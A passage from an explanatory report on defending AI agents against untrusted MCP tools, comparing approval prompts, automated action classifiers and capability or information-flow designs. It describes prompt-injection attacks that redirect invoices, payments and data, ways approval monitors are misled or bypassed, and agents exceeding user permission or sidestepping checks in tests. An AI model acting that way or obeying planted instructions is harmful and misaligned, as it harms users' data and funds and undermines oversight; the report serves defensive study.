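Yao and colleagues assume that the server and host are honest and that only the model might go wrong. This is reasonable for the database example, but an unverified server may be dishonest, in which case some of these defaults stop working.

A malicious server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Under the rule that reduced unapproved pairs to 5.4%, the host would run that tool without asking. The 5.4% figure doesn't measure how often a malicious tool would get through, because its author could use the label to put it in that group every time. A host that strictly followed the Model Context Protocol's rule on untrusted annotations would have to ignore every reassuring label from an unverified server and ask before running any of that server's tools, including the harmless ones.

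Confirmation by the server offers even less. A malicious server will not ask for permission before deleting the designer's files, and it could misuse elicitation to get information. MCP forbids servers to request passwords or payment details through a form, but a malicious server can ignore this rule. The host offers better protection because it must show which server is asking and let the user decline.

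A refusal by the host works even if the server isn't trustworthy, because the server can't receive the invoice through a call the host never forwards. This is the strongest argument for putting the default in the host. Refusing a call isn't enough when a local server is already running, so the host has to decide whether to allow a local server before starting it.

### What official guidance recommends

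National cyber agencies come closest to recommending refusal. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced joint guidance written with the Australian Signals Directorate and others. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agencies tell organisations to keep a list of approved third-party components and use nothing else. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* adds that the agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions. An agent following this guidance would refuse an unlisted tool and would need a person's approval to use a listed one for a high-impact action. The agencies also advise stopping and escalating when uncertain, which supports refusal too.

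The NSA, which co-wrote that guidance, published its own document on MCP the same month. The agency criticises the protocol as flexible and underspecified, and expects secure defaults to come from careful implementation as well as clearer specifications. It also notes that some implementations cannot record a user's approval. Without that record, a host can't detect when a tool starts doing more than the user agreed to.

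The MCP specification of July 2026 states that hosts "SHOULD" ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show them a tool's inputs before sending these to the server, but its binding terms never require hosts to ask. It does not define "sensitive". The overview's stronger wording on consent has no formal force, as noted earlier, so a host with no approval step can still conform to the specification.

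The same revision lets servers supply interactive interfaces, such as forms and charts, which the host displays. The release candidate post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains that actions started from these interfaces go through the same consent process as other tool calls. That is sensible, but if the host has no approval step, the consent process won't stop these actions.

Kale (2026), who builds agent systems that use MCP, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines where agents run. This is a good point about sessions, which the revision removed. Less has changed for consent, which the protocol could not enforce before July either.

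Two older sets of guidance also favour refusal, although neither is specific to MCP. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, recommends human approval for high-impact actions in its 2025 list for language model applications. Its 2025 list for web applications includes failing open, which means allowing an action when a check fails, as a type of error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes denying network traffic by default and allowing only authorised software to run in its general catalogue of security controls.

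Most of this advice assumes an organisation with staff who can review tools, maintain a list and respond when an agent stops. The freelance designer has no such staff. If the agent stops and escalates, the question goes to the designer, who knows whether the invoice is right but probably can't tell whether the mail server is safe.

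## Does it help to ask a person, or a second model, before each risky call?

Asking before each risky call is the usual compromise between refusing and proceeding. The host pauses, shows the proposed call and forwards it only if someone approves. Most open-source hosts don't do this by default (Yao and colleagues found no approval step in 32 of 41). Many coding tools do, and some now let a second model answer in the user's place. Asking helps only if the approver notices bad calls and the call shown is the one that runs.

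### How often people stop a dangerous command

The most direct evidence about people comes from Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

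The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that a person had approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%, and 110 dangerous commands would still have run.

People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline is usually called approval fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of how developers supervise coding agents, proposes the same pattern as a hypothesis for others to test. Most of the developers in that study found supervision demanding even when agents had reduced their workload.

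Long before AI agents, security researchers knew that many users clicked through browser warnings about suspicious websites without taking in the contents. The same was true of the permission lists that Android phones once showed before installing an app. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) points out that an agent's user is in a weaker position than someone who sees a browser warning, because the agent is the one taking the step and the approval dialog may be the user's only view of it.

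Figures from real use are consistent with this, though they are weaker evidence. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. People evidently read plans more critically than single commands, although some of those rejections must be about the software's design rather than danger.

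Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. So auto mode often replaces either a distracted reviewer or no reviewer.

The study has serious limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad approval, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was testing its own product just before making it the default. It reports no false-alarm rate for the study, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the gap is so large and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. But testers could have recognised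 the danger by reading the command, which often isn't possible with a call to an unknown tool.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code applies fixed rules before it consults a second model. The rules immediately allow actions that only read or search files, actions the user has approved in advance, and edits inside the project folder. On entering auto mode, Claude Code sets aside any advance approvals it recognises as broad enough to let arbitrary code run. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, goes to the second model, a classifier that decides whether to allow or block each action.

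The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage re-examines the same material and reasons before deciding. The user's request authorises only what it covers, so "clean up my branches" would not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools returned. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because prompt injections arrive in them. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send the user's passwords to some website, the classifier never receives the file, but it does receive the call that sends passwords to an address the user never mentioned.

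The drawback is that the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If the designer asks the agent to send an invoice to "the client", the classifier can't determine whether the agent took the email address from the designer's contacts or from a planted note. A separate detector does scan tool results for attempts to redirect the agent, and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds one.

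When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

That fallback needs a user. In the original design, an unattended run in auto mode ended once it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current *permission modes* documentation, unattended runs now start in manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise. Claude Code then denies any call that needs approval, unless the developer has written a rule for it or supplied another way to answer. Auto mode also denies an action if the server that reviews it returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out. So Claude Code fails closed in both situations, while the MCP specification leaves the behavior open.

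### What the automatic check misses

In Anthropic's March 2026 test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's own employees. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions while trying to help. That percentage is a rough estimate because it represents about nine actions out of only 52. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

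The second stage exists mainly to reduce false alarms. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls but missed only 6.6% of the overeager ones. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the call as one the user had agreed to.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and kept another secret. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about what it was protecting, including whether a code repository was public, whether it contained unsaved work, and where the agent could send different kinds of data. On the secret set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but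 missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These rates can't be compared directly with the 17% reported in March, because the tests used different actions.

An outside test gave a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, many of them deliberately ambiguous. For example, they asked the agent to cancel "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission.

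| What auto mode had to judge | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real calls by Anthropic employees | Not applicable | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 17% | Not applicable |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Dangerous commands in the tester study | 11% | Not reported |
| Apollo's attacks, before and after changes | 12%, then 7% | Not reported |
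| Ambiguous maintenance tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Part of the 81.0% comes from the fixed rules, under which the classifier never received edits to files in the project folder. Those edits made up more than a third of the actions. When the agents couldn't find the command for cancelling a job, they sometimes edited a file listing the jobs instead, which avoided the check unintentionally. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did check. Ji and colleagues tested an early version, placed permitted and forbidden targets very close together, and warn against comparing their rates with Anthropic's. Their test is useful mainly as a warning about vague requests, which are common.

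Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because people choose the mode to suit the task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic post about customers, describes an engineer who goes back to checking calls by hand when he works on live systems. If many users do that, the manual sessions would contain more opportunities for serious harm.

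In late August 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim to have found an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time. That figure covers a single attack and can't be generalized to others, but it shows why a low average miss rate offers limited reassurance against an attacker who can keep trying.

### OpenAI's reviewer and the July comparison

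OpenAI released a similar check for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews requests to do something outside it. OpenAI reports in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. Auto-review approves all but seven of the other 720, and only three of those seven reach the user.

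The reviewer rejected 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt-injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads. The rejection rate for prompt-injection cases falls to 90.2% when other kinds of injected action, such as deleting data, are included. OpenAI attributes most of the extra misses to actions that weren't serious enough to block. Trębacz and colleagues also acknowledge that human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

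Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, according to the Codex documentation, *Auto-review*. The extra context can help the reviewer work out where an address or a file came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to text that an attacker may have written. Codex interrupts the current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten denials in the last 50 reviews.

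For unverified tools, the more important difference between Codex and Claude Code is what triggers a review. Codex reviews an MCP call if the user's settings or the tool's annotations require approval, so where it relies on annotations, a dishonest server could avoid review by mislabelling its tool. Claude Code is designed to send calls to outside tools to its classifier unless a rule has already approved them.

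Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, compared the two products in July 2026 by running 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. An attack succeeded if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as fraud or the theft of private data. Trajectory withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison.

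| Models and permission mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

Anthropic's system was safer overall in this test, but the test can't show that its reviewer, auto mode, is better than OpenAI's auto-review. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without any permission checks, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch. Auto-review had more attacks to catch, and attacks succeeded about 69% less often with it than with full access.

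Anthropic lists several other limits. Both products used browser tools that Trajectory had built, without the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results. The 720 attempts were repeats of 72 scenarios, so they cover far fewer kinds of attack than 720 separate scenarios would.

### Is the approved call the one that runs?

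An attentive approver can still approve the wrong call if the approval dialog describes it inaccurately. Many agents write that description themselves, and a prompt injection may already have misled them. A misled agent could describe a command as a routine settings change when it downloads and runs a stranger's program.

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the missing property consent integrity, and defines it by four conditions:

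- A trusted program, not the agent, produces the description from the real action.
- The description includes everything relevant to security, such as where data will go.
- The agent can't alter the dialog or answer it.
- Only the exact action that the person approved can run.

European payment rules already require banks to tie the code a customer enters to the amount and recipient shown on the screen, so a criminal can't reuse it for a different transfer. An agent's actions are harder to display than a bank transfer, because the effects of a single command can be hidden inside other files.

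Weng built a prototype that describes commands and blocks substitutions. Weng assumed that other software would intercept every action and protect the dialog. On a public list of 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary programs, the prototype let 10.0% pass without a prompt, all of which used programs on its trusted list. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 normal example commands as impossible to inspect. A shorter trusted list would let fewer attacks through but cause even more prompts, which people would then stop reading.

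Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, measured how much an accurate display helps when the approver is a model. In one case, the user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added a blind copy to another address. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's own description, which left out the copy, but refused it when they read a card that a trusted program had produced from the actual call. Across 23 attacks, using the card raised the share caught from 30% to 98%.

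The accurate card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, compared with none before. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text where the body of a message should have been. Without them, the rate would have been about 2%. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many people would notice the extra address, especially after 50 prompts.

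The researchers also examined ten software kits and agent products that can pause for approval. In eight approval mechanisms, they could test whether an approval was tied to the exact call. Three passed, one passed in part, and in the other four something could change the call between approval and execution. The researchers could test seven systems for a limit on how many approval requests an agent can make in one run. None had a limit, so a compromised agent could wear its user down with repeated requests.

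Elicitation, which lets an MCP server ask the user a question, has the same weakness, except that the server writes the text. Kodathala and colleagues found that MCP's Python SDK passed this text to the host unchanged. In their test, the server asked the same question for a payment of 10 as for a payment of 10,000 to another account, and both went ahead once the test client accepted. An answer to a dishonest server's question is therefore not good evidence of what the user agreed to.

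These problems also occur in released products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent then did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed.

An approved call can have a different effect by the time it runs, which *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* terms stale consent. If the designer approves an email to a mailing list and somebody adds a member before it goes out, the call is the same but a stranger receives the message. The paper proposes trying out a risky action first and asking the user to approve its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) similarly gives a second model a report of what a command did, and keeps the changes only if the model allows them. That suits edits to local files,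 but nobody can take back an email after a remote server has sent it.

### What the approver has no way to judge

If the display is accurate, an approver can judge the action itself. The designer can notice that an invoice is going to the wrong client or that the attachment is an entire folder. A second model can compare each call with the user's request without becoming less careful over a long session. It does worse when the request is vague, as in the maintenance tests, and a person may then have information the model lacks.

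That is a reason to reserve human approval for the few calls where the person's knowledge matters. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some entirely. Some companies already do something similar. Vorwerck describes an engineering manager who configured auto mode never to approve messages to other people on its own. The designer could do the same for invoices, and would see a few prompts a week about clients they know personally.

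Another weakness of approving calls one at a time is that harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. The designer might allow an agent to read client records, and later to update a public web page, without realising that the update contains the records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that the approval screen repeat the user's original restriction and describe the combined effect of the earlier steps and the new one. The host can only describe the effect of steps it observed.

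A second model cannot observe what happens inside an outside service. Auto mode's default rules block sending data to a service the user never specified, but the designer specified the mail server and asked for the invoice to be sent. The classifier would be right to allow the call on the evidence it has. False results are also hard to catch, because the detector that scans tool results looks for planted instructions, and a false payment record contains none.

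In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a response to Anthropic's post of the same name, Willison (2026) agrees that people can't approve actions every few steps and remain careful, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He doubts that any version of auto mode could protect a user whose project instructions recommend a plausible helper program that steals data. Anthropic's rules block some downloads of unfamiliar code but exempt packages that a project already lists as requirements, so a harmful update to one of those could look like routine maintenance.

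The blind copy in Kodathala and colleagues' test was part of the agent's call, so an accurate card showed it. In `postmark-mcp`, the server's code added the copy after the call arrived. Even a fully accurate card would have shown only the right recipient, text and attachment, just as it would for a mail server that added no copy.

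## How can an agent use a tool without having to trust it?

Even when approval can't reveal what a tool does, as with `postmark-mcp`, a host can often limit what the tool can do, so the agent needs to trust it less. A tool that can reach only one message can leak or damage only that message. This approach, called capability-based security, comes from operating systems and is decades older than AI agents.

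### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

The best-known argument for it comes from Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write any file there.

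The same directory held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and could not specify to the operating system which one to use for each file. It should have used the customer's authority to write the debugging output and Tymshare's to write the statistics.

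The obvious fixes had problems. The compiler could have rejected every file in that directory, but some users might have had good reason to write there. It could have rejected the billing file by name, but then it would have needed an update whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more. The rules for opening a file also became complicated, with fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote them down.

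A capability solves the problem by combining the name of a resource with the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the output file. A customer who couldn't write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler, and knowing the file's name would not help, so the compiler would not need to check anything.

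The compiler's authority was ambient, like that of the Oura clone. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares such authority to a door that opens by itself for anyone allowed through, because the program never selects which permission to use. With capabilities, a program has to present the specific right it is using.

Miller and colleagues also answer two common objections, that capabilities can't be taken back and that they spread without control. To be able to revoke access later, the owner can hand out access to a forwarder, a small go-between that passes requests on to the resource, and then switch it off when needed. This also cuts off anyone to whom the holder passed the access. To limit spread, the systems Miller and colleagues recommend let a program pass a capability only to programs it can already reach, so an isolated program can't pass it on.

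The bearer tokens that agents use lack this second protection, because anyone who copies a token can use it. A host should therefore keep tokens out of the model's context and away from tools that don't need them.

Confused deputies are still common. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analyzed 6,137 MCP servers and found that 46.4% had missing, stored or reused authorization. This figure is the share of servers with the weakness, not the share that were attacked. Many such servers ask for permission once, keep the resulting access and use it for whoever calls next. Another program that can reach the designer's mail server may therefore be able to send mail with the designer's permission without stealing a password.

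### A formatting tool, built two ways

Suppose the designer wants a tool that tidies the layout of an email, and the only one available comes from an unknown developer.

In the usual design, the tool is a local server with a token for the designer's mailbox. The model calls `format_message` with a message number, and the tool fetches that message and returns a tidier version. A malicious tool can read the whole mailbox whenever it is running. Even an honest tool can become a confused deputy. A planted instruction might lead the model to pass it the number of a confidential message, and the tool would fetch that message because its token covers every message.

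In the capability design, the host fetches the message and gives the tool only the text. The tool runs in a sandbox with no network connection and no access to the designer's files, and it returns the formatted text. If the message has large attachments, the host can give the tool a read-only reference that works for this one message and expires when the call ends. The tool has no mailbox token, so it cannot use a message number to open another email.

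The second design protects the rest of the mailbox even if the tool is hostile, and nobody has to inspect the tool's code first. But somebody has to write the host code that fetches the message, and a tool built to fetch its own data won't work without changes. Some tools also need broad access. A tool that searches the mailbox has to read many messages, though it may not need to send or delete any.

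### Offering a tool and authorizing a call

A host also has to limit what the model can ask a tool to do, because even a trustworthy tool can cause harm if the model gives it the wrong arguments. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 everyday tasks in which researchers can plant prompt injections. The user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, which requires changing scheduled payment 7 to the new amount. The notice also contains a planted instruction to redirect payment 6 to a stranger. Both changes use the same tool, so a host that checks only the tool's name must allow both or block both.

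*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends several limits, including restricting which tools the model can see, allowing a tool only when the current step needs it, and limiting which arguments the model may use and how much data the tool returns.

Common software for building agents usually limits only which tools an agent can use. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) audited the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents work with the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools to offer, but by default none checked whether the values in a particular call were permitted before running it. They often check that an account number is in the right format, but a thief's account number would pass that check.

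The "capability gates" in the title are these lists of available tools, not capabilities in Hardy's sense. Stripe's toolkit also relies on keys with restricted permissions, but within those permissions it passes on the amount and customer that the model supplies. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote MCP server, which may have further checks. Mellafe Zuvic treats the gap as a design decision that leaves authorization to the developer rather than a software flaw.

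The same paper proposes a check called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools. For a refund tool, it would work as follows:

- The tool must be on the operator's list.
- Restricted arguments, such as the destination account, must have values that the operator has approved.
- The amount must be a valid number no higher than a fixed ceiling.
- The call must carry an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.
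- ScopeGate refuses the call if any of these checks fails or produces an error.

In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a call that sent the shop's income to an attacker's account, and ScopeGate blocked the same call. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. A language model that received the reason for each refusal then made 29 unauthorized attempts over 40 rounds, and all failed. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test.

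The system's own author ran these small tests, and ten legitimate calls are too few to show how often ScopeGate would interrupt real work. The prepared attempts did reveal that an earlier version accepted a payment whose amount was not a number. Approved lists suit a shop that always pays into the same account, but they are less convenient for the designer, whose first invoice to a new client would fail until somebody added the address.

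### Planning before reading

ScopeGate requires the permitted values in advance. CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), instead tracks where each value came from. The name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", though its capabilities are mainly labels on data. CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern (2023), which separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text.

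Suppose the designer asks an agent to send the March invoice to the address in the client's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the request and the list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the invoice there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program and fetches the email.
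3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planning model.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. These labels follow the data, so anything computed from the email also carries the email's label.
5. Before the invoice goes out, a policy for the mail tool examines the labels. It might allow an address from a known client's email and block one from a stranger's.

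If the email contains a request to forward the whole mailbox, the agent does not carry it out, because the program has no such step and the planning model never reads the request. But the email could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes control flow, meaning which steps run and in what order, from data flow, meaning which values go into them. The advance plan protects the control flow, but protecting the data flow depends on the labels and policies.

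Unlike the defences discussed earlier, this guarantee does not depend on a model recognising an attack, but enforcing it makes some legitimate tasks fail. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. They work for a security company and propose their own additions to CaMeL, but their criticisms are reasonable. They note that running two models takes longer and costs more, that each tool needs a policy written in code, and that information can still leak indirectly, for example if the number of requests an agent makes depends on a secret.

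Foerster and colleagues extended CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before choosing each step, which it can't do if the steps are planned in advance. The researchers therefore had the planning model write a program with branches for situations the agent might encounter, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

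On a test of realistic computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. False information on the screen could still lead it to take a harmful branch already in the plan. Policies help less here because a click, unlike a call to `send_email`, has no fixed meaning.

### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, relies more heavily on labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. If the agent combines trusted and untrusted data, the result is untrusted. If it combines data *x* and *y*, the permitted readers of the result are those who may read both:

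readers(*x* + *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose the designer and the client are allowed to read an invoice, and the designer and an accountant are allowed to read some private notes. Only the designer is allowed to read a message that draws on both, so the agent could not send it to the client.

The system then applies fixed rules before each call. It might allow a payment only if the decision and all the arguments rest on trusted data, and a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES can plan one step at a time. It hides untrusted results from the planning model, but the planner can have a separate model answer a narrow question about them, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer gives a prompt injection very little room to influence the planner.

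Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its policies. Without the policies, 21 attacks still succeeded against FIDES, so hiding the data was not enough. A stricter planner that never read untrusted data stopped every attack even without policies, which supports CaMeL's approach, but it completed fewer than half the tasks.

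FIDES also reduced the share of tasks completed. Averaged over AgentDojo's four kinds of tasks, the ordinary agent completed 84% without attacks or policies, and FIDES with policies completed 50%. The paper calls the loss "modest", which seems too generous for GPT-4o. But an ordinary agent under similar policies completed only 42%, so FIDES recovered some of the loss caused by the policies. FIDES did better with a stronger model, completing 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

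### Rules and tokens for each call

Some newer systems leave the agent's design unchanged and check only its tool calls. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks them against a list of rules about tools and arguments. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. A model drafts the initial rules from this request, and they permit only a search for Alice's email. When the list turns out to require a summary on Slack, the model proposes rules that also let the agent read recent mail and post to Slack.

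A program called a solver then checks whether the new rules permit any call that the old ones did not. If they do, the change needs approval. If they only remove permissions, it takes effect immediately. A prompt injection might cause the model to propose a dangerous rule, but it can't prevent the solver from detecting that the rule grants more access. Only 6% of the changes in the tests needed approval.

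With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% even when the researchers approved every change automatically. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. On another benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of useful tools. Shi and colleagues think a person would also struggle to tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust, so drafting rules does not solve the problem of choosing a tool.

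*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a related design for coding agents. Before reading any project files or tool output, a model predicts what access the task will need. The host turns this prediction into an upper limit on access for the whole task.

AgentCap is closer to Hardy's idea because it issues a short-lived token for each permitted call. In an example from *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must check the balance first, and the recipient must come from the user's request or another trusted source. A gateway verifies the token before it forwards the call. An agent can also give another agent a weaker version of its token.

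AgentCap reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o, and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent with GPT-4o on the same tasks, and it completed 68% without attacks, compared with 78% for AgentCap. Progent's generated rules often blocked legitimate tool-call arguments that the model hadn't anticipated.

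This comparison favours AgentCap somewhat, because its developers wrote the policies by hand after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tools and tasks. They finalised the policies before running the tests, but a company would not usually know its users' requests that well. They also ran each test only once and did not include attackers who adapt to the system.

### Limiting the tool itself

These systems are mostly designed for cases where hostile text may mislead the model but the tools work as described, whereas an unverified tool may not. Costa and colleagues explicitly treat tool descriptions as trusted, and ScopeGate's threat model includes the tools in the trusted part of the system. All of these checks could therefore allow a legitimate call to a dishonest mail server that keeps copies of the emails.

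A host that uses CaMeL or FIDES with an unverified tool also needs to write its own description of the tool, because the planning model reads tool descriptions and a poisoned one could influence the plan. The host also needs to label everything the tool returns as untrusted, because a server that could choose its own labels could mark a false result as trusted.

A sandbox can limit which files a local tool opens, which programs it runs and which network addresses it contacts. This would have helped against the fake exchange servers. The agent completes just as many tasks if the tool doesn't need the blocked resources, as with the formatting tool, but far fewer if it does, as when Zhu and colleagues cut off the network.

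Tallam and Miller point out that a sandbox can't prevent a program from misusing the access it has been given. If the program has permission to send mail, the sandbox can't distinguish an invoice from stolen data.

Unlike sandboxes, OAuth scopes also work with remote servers. But the company that runs the user's account defines them, and they are often broad. For example, a scope for sending mail typically covers every recipient. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao note that MCP's authorization rules, as of November 2025, did not standardise limits on a call's purpose or on the source of its arguments.

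MiniScope, a system from 2025, tries to choose the narrowest sufficient permissions automatically. It works out which permissions contain others, then uses a cost model to choose among the remaining options. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's developers do not discuss whether there is always a single best choice. For instance, an agent that needs a client's address might find it in either the contacts or the mailbox. Neither permission contains the other, so somebody has to decide which is less sensitive.

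When the available scopes are too broad, a host can use the kind of forwarder that Miller and colleagues described. The host keeps the mail token and gives a local mail tool access only to a forwarder that accepts one message to one recipient. This would have stopped the blind copy that `postmark-mcp` added, provided a sandbox also blocked the tool's other routes to the network. It would not work if the tool ran on a remote server, because its operator would already have the message.

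### What the limits cost

The table compares the designs. The FIDES, Progent and AgentCap figures are for GPT-4o on AgentDojo without attacks, but they come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| Design | What it limits | Completed tasks | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A local tool's files, programs and network | Depends on what the tool needs | The host's maker or the user |
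| OAuth scopes | What a token permits on an account | Depends on the scopes available | The service defines them, and the user or a system such as MiniScope chooses |
| ScopeGate | Tools, approved values and amounts | All ten legitimate calls allowed | The operator, by hand |
| CaMeL | The order of steps and the flow of data | 67%, according to Tallam and Miller | The developer, with a policy for each tool |
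| FIDES | Data that can influence a call or leave through it | From 84% to 50% | The developer, who sets labels and rules |
| Progent | Tools and arguments | Little change in Shi and colleagues' tests, but from 81% to 68% in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's | A model, with approval for wider access |
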